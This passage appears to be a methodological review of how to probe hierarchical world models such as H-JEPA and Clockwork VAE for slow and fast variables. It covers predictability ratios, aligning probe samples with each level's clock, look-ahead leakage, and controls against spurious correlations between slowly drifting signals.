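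Zhang and colleagues picked this episode from the first 64 because its ratio was closest to the value for the whole dataset, and they describe it as representative. But its slow and fast variables are more clearly separated than those in most episodes, which have a median ratio of 6.4 and an interquartile range of 4.9 to 7.8. Any one episode also gives only a rough estimate, since 81 frames cover little more than two typical cycles of the position signal. That is a good reason to pool episodes, but reporting the spread as well shows how much they vary.

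The gaps range from 3.1 to 12.7 for AntMaze, FourRoomDistractors and a humanoid robot dataset, and from 1.2 to 1.6 for Push-T, Cube and DROID. Only the group with the larger gaps showed clear selective abstraction.

Adding a variable to the list either widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The gap also compares the variables only with each other, not with the levels' time steps. In H-JEPA's simulated environments, levels 2, 3 and 4 take one step for every 2, 4 and 8 level-1 frames. Level 2 therefore samples AntMaze's typical body cycle about twice, and level 3 about once, while both sample the position cycle many times. If the typical periods were 400 and 3,320 frames instead, the gap would still be 8.3, but both variables would change slowly relative to every level's step. It seems best to report each variable's typical period and each level's step alongside the gap.

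### Slowness and predictability

H-JEPA's prediction loss has no term for speed. It favors dropping whatever an upper level cannot predict, whether fast or slow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that signals that differ in frequency do not necessarily differ in predictability, because fast periodic motion can remain predictable. *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis* (Weghenkel, Fischer and Wiskott, 2016) defines predictability directly, as low variance of the next data point given the previous ones.

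Zhang and colleagues relate the two properties through a ratio. For a feature $f$ with unit variance, the roughness $\varrho$ is its average squared change between frames, a discrete version of SFA's $\Delta$. The irreducible error $\mathcal{E}$ is the error of the best possible prediction of the next value from the current value and the action. Theta is the fraction of the feature's motion that is unpredictable:

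$$\varrho = \mathbb{E}\,(f_{t+1} - f_t)^2, \qquad \mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\,\big(f_{t+1} - \mathbb{E}[f_{t+1} \mid f_t, a_t]\big)^2, \qquad \theta = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\varrho}.$$

A predictor can always guess that nothing will change, and its error is then $\varrho$. The best predictor cannot do worse, so $\mathcal{E} \le \varrho$ and theta lies between 0 and 1. For the ratio they cite Weghenkel and Wiskott's *Slowness as a Proxy for Temporal Predictability* (2018), which compares the two properties empirically. The inequality gives one reason why slowness can serve as a proxy for predictability, since a feature that barely changes between frames must be easy to predict one frame ahead. But a feature can also change a lot and still be predictable.

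Three cases show what theta measures:

- If the action fully determines a robot arm's motion, the irreducible error is 0 and so is theta.
- If a feature takes a fresh random value at every frame, the best guess is its mean, with an error of 1. The difference between two independent values has a variance of 2, so theta is 1/2.
- In a random walk, each change is independent of everything before it. The best guess is no change, and theta is 1.

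Theta can be high even when the prediction error is small. If a variable drifts at random, with a correlation $r$ between successive frames and no other structure, its roughness is $2(1-r)$ and its irreducible error is $1-r^2$, so theta, the ratio of error to roughness, is $(1+r)/2$. With $r = 0.95$, theta is 0.975, nearly twice its value for independent random draws, but the error is about 0.1, a tenth of its value for those draws. Nearly all of the change between frames is unpredictable, but the change is small. Researchers should therefore report the error alongside theta.

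Theta also depends on how much context the predictor receives. Suppose a leg swings back and forth with a period of four frames. We cannot tell which way it is moving from its current position alone, and theta is 1/2, the same as for pure noise. If we also know its previous position, we can predict the next one exactly. An estimate of theta should therefore use the same context as the model. In the simulated environments, H-JEPA's predictor receives three states during training.

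Zhang and colleagues estimated theta for a trained DROID model by dividing the predictor's error by the error of predicting no change. They got 0.51, so the predictor failed to predict about half of the motion in the model's latent state. The same method works for a named variable such as a joint angle. A researcher would train a small network to predict the variable's next value, then divide its error by the error of predicting no change. If the network were poorly trained, the estimate of theta would be too high.

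### What a longer stride does to each variable

An upper level has to predict further ahead, which affects some variables much more than others. The table compares four idealised variables with unit variance at one and eight frames ahead. Eight frames is one step of level 4 in H-JEPA's simulated environments.

| Variable | Roughness over 1 frame | Error 1 frame ahead | Theta | Error 8 frames ahead |
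|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moved only by known actions | Depends on the actions | 0 | 0 | 0 if all the actions are known |
| Swing with a 4-frame period, direction known | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh random value every frame | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random drift with $r = 0.95$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The swing is as rough as the random values, but level 4 could predict it perfectly. If sampled every eight frames, the leg would always be in the same place. An upper level can therefore retain a fast periodic motion. A real robot's gait is less regular, and small variations in timing add up, so a leg's position may become unpredictable after several strides even if it is easy to predict over one.

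The random drift has an autocorrelation time of about 20 frames and counts as slow at level 1. But more than half of its variance is unpredictable eight frames ahead, so an upper level with limited capacity might discard it. Rare teleports cause a similar problem in FourRoomDistractors. One prediction spans 5 environment steps at level 1 and 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. If the teleports occur independently at their average rate of one every 35 steps, the chance of at least one during a prediction is 13% at level 1 and 25%, 44% and 68% at the levels above. The distractor may therefore be a poor candidate for an upper level to keep, even if it is easy to follow most of the time.

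Compressing actions can also make variables under the agent's control harder to predict. One level-2 step in AntMaze covers 80 motor commands, which H-JEPA compresses into four numbers. Even if the full commands determined every joint angle exactly, those four numbers might not. Theta could then be 0 at level 1 and well above 0 at level 2, so it needs a separate estimate at each level, using that level's stride and version of the actions.

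AntMaze and FourRoomDistractors both pair a slow variable with a fast one that is harder to predict over long intervals, so they cannot show whether an upper level keeps a variable because it is slow or because it is predictable. Adding a fan that turns at a constant speed would help, because its angle changes quickly but predictably. An upper level could keep the angle if predictability matters, but should lose it if slowness does. Lighting that drifts slowly and at random would add a variable that is slow but hard to predict. The fan's period should not divide evenly into any level's stride, or the fan will appear to stand still at that level.

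## Aligning probe samples and targets with each level's clock

Each training example for a probe pairs a latent state with the true value of a variable. In a single-level model, every frame supplies one example. In a hierarchical model, an upper level's state at frame 50 may date from frame 37 and contain information from frame 72, so it is less obvious which value to pair it with. A poor choice can make a level appear to have discarded a fast variable that it has stored exactly.

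### Building the dataset for a probe

For a model such as Clockwork VAE, whose upper levels tick at fixed intervals, a researcher can build the dataset in five steps:

1. List the frames at which each level ticks.
2. Take one row per tick. Between ticks the model only copies the old state, so the extra rows contain nothing new about it.
3. Record which frames could have influenced each state, whether through the level's own input or through another level.
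4. Choose the target. The main options are the variable's value at the tick, its mean over the window of frames that the state covers, and its value at the next tick.
5. Score every level on the same moments. The slowest level's ticks are convenient, because in Clockwork VAE all the lower levels tick then too.

The first step can go wrong with recorded data. The cameras for DROID, the collection of real robot videos, ran at 15 frames per second, but the video files are labeled 60. Zhang and colleagues point out that two earlier world models used a loader that relies on this label. The loader was set to four frames per second but delivered one. The clock is therefore worth checking against the timestamps as well as the frame numbers.

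### A worked example

The table describes the states that a three-level Clockwork VAE with a stride of 6 holds at frame 50 of a 100-frame sequence.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick that produced the state | 50 | 49 | 37 |
| Frames in that tick's window | 50 | 49 to 54 | 37 to 72 |
| Distinct states in 100 frames | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| Distinct states with a complete window | 100 | 16 | 2 |

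The last level-2 window covers frames 97 to 102 and the last level-3 window covers frames 73 to 108, so both run past the end of the sequence. It seems safest to leave those two states out.

A dataset with one row per frame would have 100 level-3 rows but only three distinct level-3 states. If a researcher then split the rows at random, copies of the same state would end up in both the fitting set and the test set, and a flexible probe could score well by memorising them. (Even distinct states from one video are not fully independent, which reduces the effective sample size further.)

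With one row per tick, all three levels have complete windows at frames 1 and 37, so each sequence gives two rows for comparing them. Saxena and colleagues generated two million frames of Moving MNIST, or 20,000 separate 100-frame sequences, which would give 40,000 rows. That is fewer than the 50,000 the LeWorldModel protocol uses for fitting, but a researcher can generate more because the digits are synthetic.

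Longer videos are a less reliable way to get more rows. A 1,000-frame video contains 27 complete level-3 intervals, but the level-3 recurrent network never made more than three updates in a row in training, so its state after 20 updates may be unlike any it reached then. The two usable ticks also differ, because the state at frame 1 depends only on its own window, while the state at frame 37 can also carry information from the first window. It would therefore be sensible to report them separately.

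### How copied states can imitate abstraction

Suppose a researcher ignores the ticks and fits one probe to all the frames, pairing each copied state with the variable's current value. The following calculation illustrates what would happen, but it is not a measurement from a trained model.

Let $y$ be a variable with zero mean and unit variance, whose autocorrelation at a lag of $d$ frames is $\rho^d$. Suppose the level-3 state holds the value of $y$ exactly at each tick $\tau$, and nothing else about $y$. The model copies this state for 36 frames, so the rows pair $y_\tau$ with targets $y_{\tau+d}$ for $d = 0$ to 35. A linear probe has to use one weight $w$ for all of them. Its average squared error is

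$$\frac{1}{36}\sum_{d=0}^{35} \mathbb{E}\,(y_{\tau+d} - w\,y_\tau)^2 = 1 - 2wm + w^2, \qquad m = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{d=0}^{35}\rho^d.$$

The best weight is $w = m$, which leaves an error of $1 - m^2$, so the R-squared is $m^2$. For $\rho = 0.99$, $m$ is 0.843 and the R-squared is 0.71. For $\rho = 0.9$, $m$ is 0.272 and the R-squared is 0.07.

The same calculation for level 2, which copies its state for six frames, completes the picture:

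| Variable | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ($\rho = 0.99$) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fast ($\rho = 0.9$) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

All three levels encode both variables perfectly, and a probe fitted only to the rows at the ticks would give an R-squared of 1 for both at every level. These numbers look like selective abstraction because the R-squared for the fast variable falls almost to zero from level to level, while the slow variable remains largely recoverable. A variable that never changed within an episode would score 1 at every level even without restricting the rows.

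Telling the probe how old each state is would not solve the problem, because the state does not contain the information about later frames. With a separate weight for every age, the R-squared becomes the average of $\rho^{2d}$, which is 0.72 for the slow variable and 0.15 for the fast one.

The effect could be large. The digits in Moving MNIST move at 2 to 6 pixels per frame, so in one level-3 interval a digit travels between 72 and 216 pixels in an image only 64 pixels wide. Even a state that recorded the digit's position perfectly at the tick would carry little information about its position 30 frames later.

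A simple check is to plot the probe's score against the age of the state. If the score is high at the tick and falls with age, the level holds the variable and the problem is how samples are paired with targets. If the score is already low at the tick, the level may lack the variable or hold some other summary of it, such as an average.

### Choosing between the tick and the window

Clockwork VAE's upper levels could plausibly hold an average, because the encoder sums the embeddings of all the frames in a window. In the illustration above, suppose the level-3 state holds the mean of $y$ over its 36 frames instead of the value at the tick. A probe for the value at the tick would have an R-squared of 0.80 for the slow variable but only 0.19 for the fast one. The scores are the same if the state holds the value at the tick and the probe targets the mean. Either mismatch lowers the score more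 for fast variables, so it seems best to report scores for both targets before concluding that a level has lost information.

The NMSE for each of the two targets needs to use that target's own variance. Averaging over 36 frames reduces the variance of the fast variable from 1 to 0.39, so dividing the error for the window mean by the variance of the original values would understate the NMSE by a factor of about 2.5.

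Averaging some variables over a window gives misleading targets. The mean of the angles 350° and 10° is 180°, though the average direction is 0°, so for an angle the targets should be the mean of its sine and the mean of its cosine. The distractor dot in FourRoomDistractors occasionally teleports, and its mean position over a window that includes a teleport may be a place it never visited. For variables that jump like this, the value at the tick is a better target.

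For a window target, a fair comparison is between the level-3 state and the average of the 36 level-1 states from the same window. A single level-1 state, such as the one at frame 37, comes from one image and cannot be expected to give the mean over the next 35 frames. With a linear probe, averaging the states gives the same answer as averaging the probe's 36 predictions. But averaging also reduces the random noise in the level-1 states, which are 36 separate samples. It does not reduce the noise in the level-3 state, which is one sample repeated across the window. To treat the levels equally, a researcher can first average each state over many runs of the whole model on the same video.

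The speech study by Havtorn and colleagues is a useful precedent because it averaged latent states over each phoneme, so the windows followed the phonemes rather than the model's clock. A 10-millisecond phoneme covers two or three level-1 states but less than a third of one 32-millisecond level-2 interval, and the level-2 state must also reflect the neighbouring sounds. This puts level 2 at a disadvantage on short phonemes, whatever it has learned. The spectrogram in the same comparison had one row every 64 audio samples, which matches level 1's clock, but each row covered 256 samples, four times the window of a level-1 state.

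### States that contain information from later frames

In Clockwork VAE, using the value at the next tick as the target barely tests prediction, because the level-3 posterior at frame 37 is conditioned on every frame up to 72 and the next tick is at frame 73. In the illustration, a state that only held the value from frame 72 would score 0.98 for the slow variable and 0.81 for the fast one.

Comparisons between levels have a similar problem. Suppose the target is the variable's value 20 frames after the tick. The level-3 posterior's input already includes that frame, so a probe on it could score 1 without any prediction. A probe on a level-1 state that encoded only the current value could score at most 0.67 for the slow variable and 0.01 for the fast one. Level 3 would then wrongly appear to be much better at looking ahead.

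Information can also flow downwards, because each level's update uses a posterior sample from the level above at every tick. The level-1 state at frame 50 receives only frame 50 directly, but it depends on a level-2 state whose window extends to frame 54. That state depends on a level-3 state whose window extends to frame 72, so information from frame 72 could have reached any of the three levels. The researcher should therefore record both each state's own window and the latest frame that could have influenced it by any route.

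One sign of this would be a jump in level 1's score at the upper ticks. Suppose a level-1 probe is trained to decode where a digit will be 10 frames later. At frame 36, no level has received input from beyond frame 36, so the probe can succeed only if the model has predicted the movement. At frame 37, the model computes a new level-3 state using frames up to 72, and this state may already contain the digit's position at frame 47. If the score rises suddenly at frames 37 and 73 and falls near the end of each interval, level 1 is probably receiving information about later frames from the levels above.

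Switching from the posterior to the prior at one level does not remove the problem. The level-2 prior at frame 49 does not use frames 49 to 54, but it still depends on the level-3 posterior from frame 37. A proper test of prediction has to withhold images from every level at once, starting after a frame where all their windows end. The evaluation by Saxena and colleagues does this by giving the models 36 frames, exactly one level-3 window and six level-2 windows, and then running every level on its prior. Probing the states from frame 37 onwards would show what the model had predicted.

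At the top level, probing the deterministic and stochastic parts of the state separately would also partly solve the problem, without changing how the model runs. The deterministic part of the level-3 state at frame 37 depends only on the previous level-3 state, and so only on frames 1 to 36. The stochastic part adds information from frames 37 to 72. Separate probes would therefore distinguish information carried forward from information just added. This does not work at lower levels, because the deterministic part there also depends on the state of the level above.

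Look-ahead can help a model approximate the true posterior better, since later observations are often evidence about the present. Havtorn and colleagues distinguish filtering, in which the posterior uses only the observations so far, from smoothing, in which it uses the whole sequence. Of the single-level speech models they tested, the VRNN performs filtering, and the SRNN performs smoothing with a second recurrent network that runs backwards in time. Inference in Clockwork VAE falls between filtering and smoothing.

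Look-ahead also doesn't guarantee a better probe score. With all the labelled speech, the phoneme error rate was 26.0% for the SRNN and 23.2% for the VRNN. However, the phoneme recognition network read the states in both directions, so it could look ahead itself and had less to gain from states computed with look-ahead.

### Slow variables that reach level 1 from above

The same downward connections can carry slow information, such as the texture of a maze's walls, from level 3 to level 1. We should therefore not expect probes to score higher on slow variables at an upper level than at level 1, even when the model stores those variables at the upper level. Equal scores are consistent with storage at level 3, at level 1 or at both. The loss of fast variables at upper levels is still informative, because nothing passes upwards from the level-1 state in this model.

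Finding out where the texture comes from requires intervening on the model. Saxena and colleagues did this by hiding the context frames from the top level alone and inspecting the mazes that the model generated. A researcher could run the same test with a probe instead of inspecting the mazes, by fitting it to ordinary level-1 states and then applying it to level-1 states generated under an uninformed top level. The test should use only frames after the input images stop, because before then level 1 gets the texture directly from the images.

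*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) describes a robot navigation system with a similar connection. The lower level's update takes the upper level's current stochastic state as an input, so the same caution applies. But H-JEPA's encoders pass information only upwards, so if a probe finds a slow variable in a level-1 state, the level-1 encoder extracted it from the current observation.

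### Encoding every frame at every level

Because of how its encoders work, H-JEPA avoids most of these alignment problems. Its level-$\ell$ state is

$$z^{(\ell)}_t = E^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}_{t s_\ell},\, \dots,\, z^{(\ell-1)}_{t s_\ell + w_\ell - 1}\big),$$

where $s_\ell$ is the stride and $w_\ell$ is the window, the number of lower-level states that go into each upper-level state. Zhang and colleagues set the window to 1 in all their experiments. The level-2 encoder then turns one level-1 state into one level-2 state, and the stride affects only which states the model computes during training. Once training is over, there is nothing to stop a researcher from applying the encoders to every frame.

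Zhang and colleagues collect their probe data this way. They freeze the model and pass every frame of a held-out set through the whole hierarchy without striding. This gives one state per level per frame, with no copied rows and no information from later frames. All levels are scored on the same moments and draw on the same observation. In AntMaze, each level has 500,000 rows for fitting the probes. Keeping only the frames on level 4's own clock would leave at most an eighth of those rows.

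The method is valid only if the upper encoders have learned to handle frames at every position relative to the stride. The published numbers suggest that training clips started at many different points in each episode. If they had always started at the first frame, level 4 would have seen only every eighth level-1 frame. For AntMaze, the four-level model had 6,950,000 training clips from 25,000 episodes, or 278 per episode, which is the number of possible starting points in a 402-step episode if each clip reserves 125 steps. For DROID, Zhang and colleagues kept every recorded frame when they compressed the videos, because keeping only the frames needed at the training rate would have removed the variation in starting position.

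Each H-JEPA level is computed from the one below, so level 2 cannot contain information about the current scene that level 1 lacks. If a probe does better at level 2, either the variable has become easier to decode or the level-1 probe was not good enough. In Clockwork VAE, a better score at an upper level could reflect extra information, because each level receives its own input from the images.

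A single frame, however, does not show movement. In the two manipulation tasks, the encoder receives one image at a time, but the targets include the velocity of the Push-T agent and the joint velocities of the robot arm. If a velocity had an NMSE near 1 at every level, the encoder's input would be a more likely explanation than abstraction. H-JEPA's predictor could still infer the velocity, because it receives three states during training. A researcher can test for this by giving the probe three successive states too. These span 10 environment steps at level 1 and 80 at level 4, so an upper level may still miss quick changes of direction.

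With longer windows, a researcher could still encode every frame by sliding the window along, but the states would then include information from later frames. For example, with a stride of 2 and a window of 4 at both upper levels, a level-2 state would cover 4 level-1 frames and a level-3 state would cover 10. The researcher would also have to keep the spacing inside each window the same as in training, so that level 3 still received level-2 states two frames apart.

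Encoding every frame shows what information the encoders keep, but testing the predictors requires following each level's training stride. From environment step 100 in AntMaze, one prediction leads to step 105 at level 1, and to steps 110, 120 and 140 at the levels above. Probing each level after one prediction would therefore compare four different horizons. To compare them all at step 140, level 1 has to make eight predictions in a row, level 2 four, level 3 two and level 4 one. But this disadvantages the lower levels, because they were trained only with true states as inputs, never with their own predictions. Reporting both comparisons would be informative.

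Zhang and colleagues align predictions in this way when they study planning. In a two-level model with a stride of 3, they encode a held-out trajectory at both levels but keep only every third level-2 state as a subgoal. From each subgoal, they run the level-1 predictor forward three steps, pass the result through the level-2 encoder and measure its distance from the next subgoal. Both vectors then represent the same moment in the same latent space.

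### Levels with recurrent memory

Encoding every frame is not valid for Clockwork VAE's upper levels. Each update of the level-3 recurrent network covers 36 frames of change. If a researcher ran it at every frame, successive windows would share 35 of their 36 frames, and the network would process one frame of movement as if it were 36. It would also make 100 updates in a sequence where it made three during training. A poor probe score might then only reflect running the network outside its training conditions.

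Running the model 36 times, starting each run one frame later than the last, gives a level-3 state for every frame without this problem. In a 135-frame video, each run can cover 100 frames, and its two complete level-3 windows start at its 1st and 37th frames. Together the runs give one level-3 state for each of frames 1 to 72. Each run keeps to the clock and sequence length used in training. The method takes 36 times the computation, and the windows of neighbouring states overlap heavily, so the 72 rows hold much less information than 72 rows from separate videos. But it shows whether the results depend on where the ticks fall, as they might when a variable is periodic.

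One row per frame is correct for any recurrent level that computed a new state at every frame during training, including every level in the version of Clockwork VAE where all levels tick at every frame. That version also shrinks every window to one frame, so if its upper levels scored differently from the ordinary model's, the cause could be either the slower clock or the look-ahead.

It also applies to models that make a level slow with a long time constant, such as the robot controller by Fujii and Murata and the navigation system described above. These models produce no copied rows, but their slow states respond late. With a time constant of 32, a slow unit takes about 22 steps to move halfway towards a new value. A probe for a variable's current value may therefore do worse than a probe for its value some steps earlier, or for an average weighted towards recent steps. Trying several lags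 would help distinguish a variable that the state encodes late from one that it doesn't encode.

Some slow states summarise a fixed window of recent observations. *State of Mind* (2026) presents a world model of brain recordings whose slow state summarises the last $L$ fast states, each based on the last $m$ observations. The model computes a new slow state at every step from the last $L + m - 1$ observations, so a window target should cover the past. But when the model predicts ahead, it advances the slow and fast states together and does not recompute the slow state from the fast ones. A probe fitted to encoded slow states may therefore fail on predicted ones, even if both contain the same information.

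In the driving model *Drive-HWM* (2026), the slow part runs once every $N$ steps but produces a sequence of future latent states. At each step, the fast part uses the state for the current time. One row per step is again appropriate because the states differ, but each group of $N$ rows comes from a single run of the slow part and uses no observations from after that run. If the score falls with the age of the run, the decline measures how quickly the slow part's predictions become inaccurate and is not caused by copying.

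## Fitting the probes and ruling out false positives

Even when every state has the right target, a probe can appear to recover a slow variable that the model does not encode. Two unrelated signals that both drift slowly will often rise and fall together throughout a recording, and a probe can fit that coincidence as easily as a real relationship. This error tends to favour the hypothesis being tested, because it is most likely when probing slow levels for slow variables.

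### Why unrelated slow signals correlate

Take one entry of a latent state, $x$, and a target variable, $y$, that has nothing to do with it. Suppose both have zero mean and unit variance, and their autocorrelations at a lag of $k$ frames are $a^k$ and $b^k$. Their correlation $r$ over $n$ frames is roughly the average of $x_t y_t$. It is zero on average, but it varies from one recording to the next:

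$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,s} (ab)^{|t-s|} \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.$$

With independent samples the variance would be $1/n$. The two series are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent samples, a number known as the effective sample size. For 10,000 frames with $a = b = 0.99$, it is about 100.

The typical chance correlation is then 0.1 instead of 0.01. The usual 5% significance test, if it assumes 10,000 independent samples, accepts any correlation above about 0.02 in absolute value, so about 84% of unrelated pairs with these autocorrelations would pass.

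The table keeps the state's autocorrelation at 0.99 and varies the target's:

| Target's autocorrelation | Effective sample size for 10,000 frames | Typical chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 576 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 3,378 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The problem is serious only when both series are slow. It is worst when a level-3 state is paired with a slow variable, and fairly minor when the same state is paired with a very fast one. Chance alone can therefore produce something like the expected pattern, in which slow variables appear recoverable at the top level and fast ones do not.

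A probe also combines many entries at once. Each level of Clockwork VAE has 220 entries in most of the experiments, so with about 100 effective samples, a linear probe could fit an unrelated target almost perfectly.

The formula assumes a recording much longer than the autocorrelation time. If a variable stays constant within each episode, the effective sample size is at most the number of episodes, however many frames they contain.

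### How neuroscientists encountered the problem

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular choice. It changes over tens of trials as the animal learns, and many neurons' firing rates drift at a similar pace.

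They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks, paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions and applied the standard regression test. The test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a positive result could not distinguish the two types of neuron.

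Real recordings showed the same problem. With simulated action values that had no connection to the experiments, the test picked out 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% of 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% of neurons from rats' basal ganglia. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of trial blocks per session, but the false positive rate did not fall. With more trials, a smaller correlation is enough for significance, while the chance correlation with a random walk does not shrink.

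As a remedy, they compared each neuron's fit to action values from its own session with its fit to action values from other sessions. In the basal ganglia recordings, this cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, at a significance level of 1%. The stricter test also detected fewer of the simulated neurons that did encode action values, 29% instead of 42%. A reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, argues that these signals exist but agrees that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values make them hard to demonstrate rigorously.

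*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) compared neural activity with a target no mouse could encode, the price of Bitcoin at the time. Of 40,010 neurons recorded in 58 mice, 70.5% correlated significantly with the price, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 34.7% still correlated with the price. Removing the slow trends from the prices sharply reduced the number of correlated neurons, while removing the faster fluctuations slightly increased it.

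### Splitting by episode, not by frame

Probing studies normally test on held-out data, which might seem to prevent such errors. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, showed that it often does not. He simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten slowly drifting neurons and a behavioural variable that was independent of them, either a binary variable that switched every 50 to 70 trials or a continuous one that drifted. He then predicted the variable from the neurons by linear regression, using three kinds of split within each session. The table shows how often, in 1,000 simulations, the held-out predictions beat a guess made without the neurons:

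| How the trials were split | Binary variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into consecutive blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Fitting on earlier blocks, testing on later ones | 1% | 61% |

A random split puts each test trial next to trials the probe was fitted on. Splitting the session into consecutive blocks separates them further, but two slowly changing signals can still be correlated by chance across both the training and test blocks. Harris explains that a real correlation between two time series has to hold across repeats of the experiment, and a single session counts as only one repeat, however long it is.

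Researchers who work with simulators can generate as many repeats as they need. They should assign whole episodes to the fitting, validation or test set, so that the probe can't score well on the test set by using coincidences from the fitting episodes. Drawing frames at random would put frames from the same episode in more than one set. For example, Maes and colleagues collected 10,000 TwoRoom episodes. If a researcher drew 50,000 fitting frames from them at random, each episode would supply five on average, and about 99% of randomly drawn test frames would come from an episode also used for fitting.

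The risk is greatest for variables that stay constant within an episode. Suppose each robot recording has its own background and a cup of unknown weight. A flexible probe could learn which weight went with each background. If the training and test data were split by frame, the probe would appear to decode weight from a state that contained only the background. Its score would fall to about zero if the data were split by episode instead. A large drop when the split changes is the usual sign of this failure.

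Recordings from the same room or demonstrator are also related, so with real robot data it seems safer to hold out whole rooms as well, if there are enough of them.

### Swapping targets between episodes

Splitting the data by episode removes most of the bias, but a probe can still score well on a few held-out episodes by luck. To measure this effect, the researcher pairs the latent states from each episode with the target's trajectory from another, matching them by time since the start. They then refit the probe and score it on held-out episodes whose targets have also been swapped. Repeating this a few hundred times with new pairings gives the range of scores to expect when the states contain no information specific to the episode.

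If the real score is 0.40 and the swapped scores lie between −0.05 and 0.03, chance is a poor explanation for the real score. If the swapped scores are instead around 0.35, the probe mostly relies on something all the episodes share, such as a robot that always starts from the same corner.

This is the session permutation method that Harris recommends. It needs at least five sessions to reach significance, because five sessions have 120 possible orderings. In Meijer's data, it reduced the false positive rate to 5.6%.

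Swapping has to keep each trajectory intact. Shuffling individual frames also breaks the link between state and target, but it makes the target change quickly, so the resulting scores are far too low a baseline for a slow variable. When Meijer shuffled the time points of the prices, 41.5% of neurons still appeared significant.

The episodes used for a swap also need to come from the same conditions. In AntMaze, swapping targets between goal-directed and wandering episodes would remove any relationship that came only from the difference between the two kinds, so the real score would look better than it should.

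For a single long recording, Harris suggests the linear shift test, which he introduced in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020). It compares how well the middle section of the target fits the simultaneous states with how well it fits states from earlier and later sections. With 19 shifts in each direction, a relationship counts as significant at the 5% level in the conservative version only if the unshifted fit is the best of all 39 fits. The test's false positive rate was below 3% in both of Harris's scenarios with unrelated variables, and it detected 100% of the real relationships with the binary variable and 89% with the continuous one.

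The guarantee against false positives requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not depend on the time since the start. *A Spectral Boundary for Independence Learnability* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only when the series are independent, so it does not ensure that the test will detect a real dependence. For example, the test could miss a real relationship in Clockwork VAE, because the model's level-3 states look ahead and may match the target best at a shift of several frames.

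### Untrained networks, raw observations and elapsed time

A probe can score well above chance even if training contributed little. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture, latent size and clocks shows how much of the score comes from the design. The clocks matter because an upper level that sums 36 frames of input will blur fast variables and preserve slow ones even with random weights. If the gap in scores between slow and fast variables is the same in the untrained and trained models, training did not produce the selective abstraction.

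For a model such as H-JEPA, whose upper encoders read only the level below, a researcher could also test a version that keeps the trained level 1 and randomises level 2. A random encoder would not favour variables for being slow, so a pattern similar to the fully trained model's would suggest that level 1 already represents slow variables more prominently than fast ones.

A probe on the raw observations shows which variables can be decoded without a learned representation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026, not the Zhang who led the H-JEPA work) included this control when probing IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models of Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on the pixels recovered the paddle's position with an R-squared of 0.9989 and the score with 0.9998. The best layer of IRIS reached 0.9994 and 1.0000, so these results are almost no evidence of what IRIS learned.

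The result for the ball's horizontal position looks clearer, with an R-squared of 0.85 for IRIS and −1.31 for the pixels. Zhang concludes that the world models extract structure that the pixels do not readily provide. But the pixel probe probably overfitted, since its squared error was more than twice that of guessing the mean, even though the ball is visible on the screen. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 frames leaves only 8,000 frames for fitting. A stronger penalty on the weights, or a small convolutional network, would make a fairer baseline. Zhang's other two controls, a network with random weights and shuffled labels, also scored well below zero, so they too may understate what a well-fitted probe could achieve.

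The raw-observation probe should get the same input as the level it is compared with. For level 3 of Clockwork VAE, that means all 36 frames, since a probe given a single frame would be too easy to beat.

The researcher also needs a baseline that predicts the probed variable from elapsed time alone, because many variables change in a similar way in every episode. The Push-T data consists of expert demonstrations with a fixed goal for the block, so the block's position late in an episode is probably easy to guess from the time. To build the baseline, the researcher fits a flexible curve to the variable as a function of time since the start of the episode and scores it on held-out episodes. If the curve does as well as the probe on the latent state, the state may encode only elapsed time, which is a real possibility for a recurrent upper level. A stricter test is to subtract the fitted curve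 from the variable and probe for the remainder.

### Comparing levels on equal terms

A larger latent state gives a probe more inputs and more weights, so the probe can score better even if the state contains no more information. The MLP probe in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* has one hidden layer of 256 units. With a 192-dimensional latent state and a two-dimensional target, it has about 50,000 weights, roughly one for each fitting example, while a linear probe has 386. Doubling the size of the state would nearly double both counts.

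The simplest way to keep latent size from causing a difference in probe scores between levels is to train every level with the same size. Otherwise, a researcher can reduce the larger state to the size of the smaller one, for example by keeping its directions of greatest variance, and fit the probes again. If the difference disappears, size may have caused it. The reduction can also discard a variable encoded in a low-variance direction, so the scores from before the reduction are worth publishing too.

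Every level should also have the same number of fitting examples, drawn from the same episodes, and the same amount of tuning. The penalty on the weights need not be the same, because its effect depends on the scale of the latent entries, which may differ between levels. It is better to standardise the entries and choose the penalty for each level on validation episodes.

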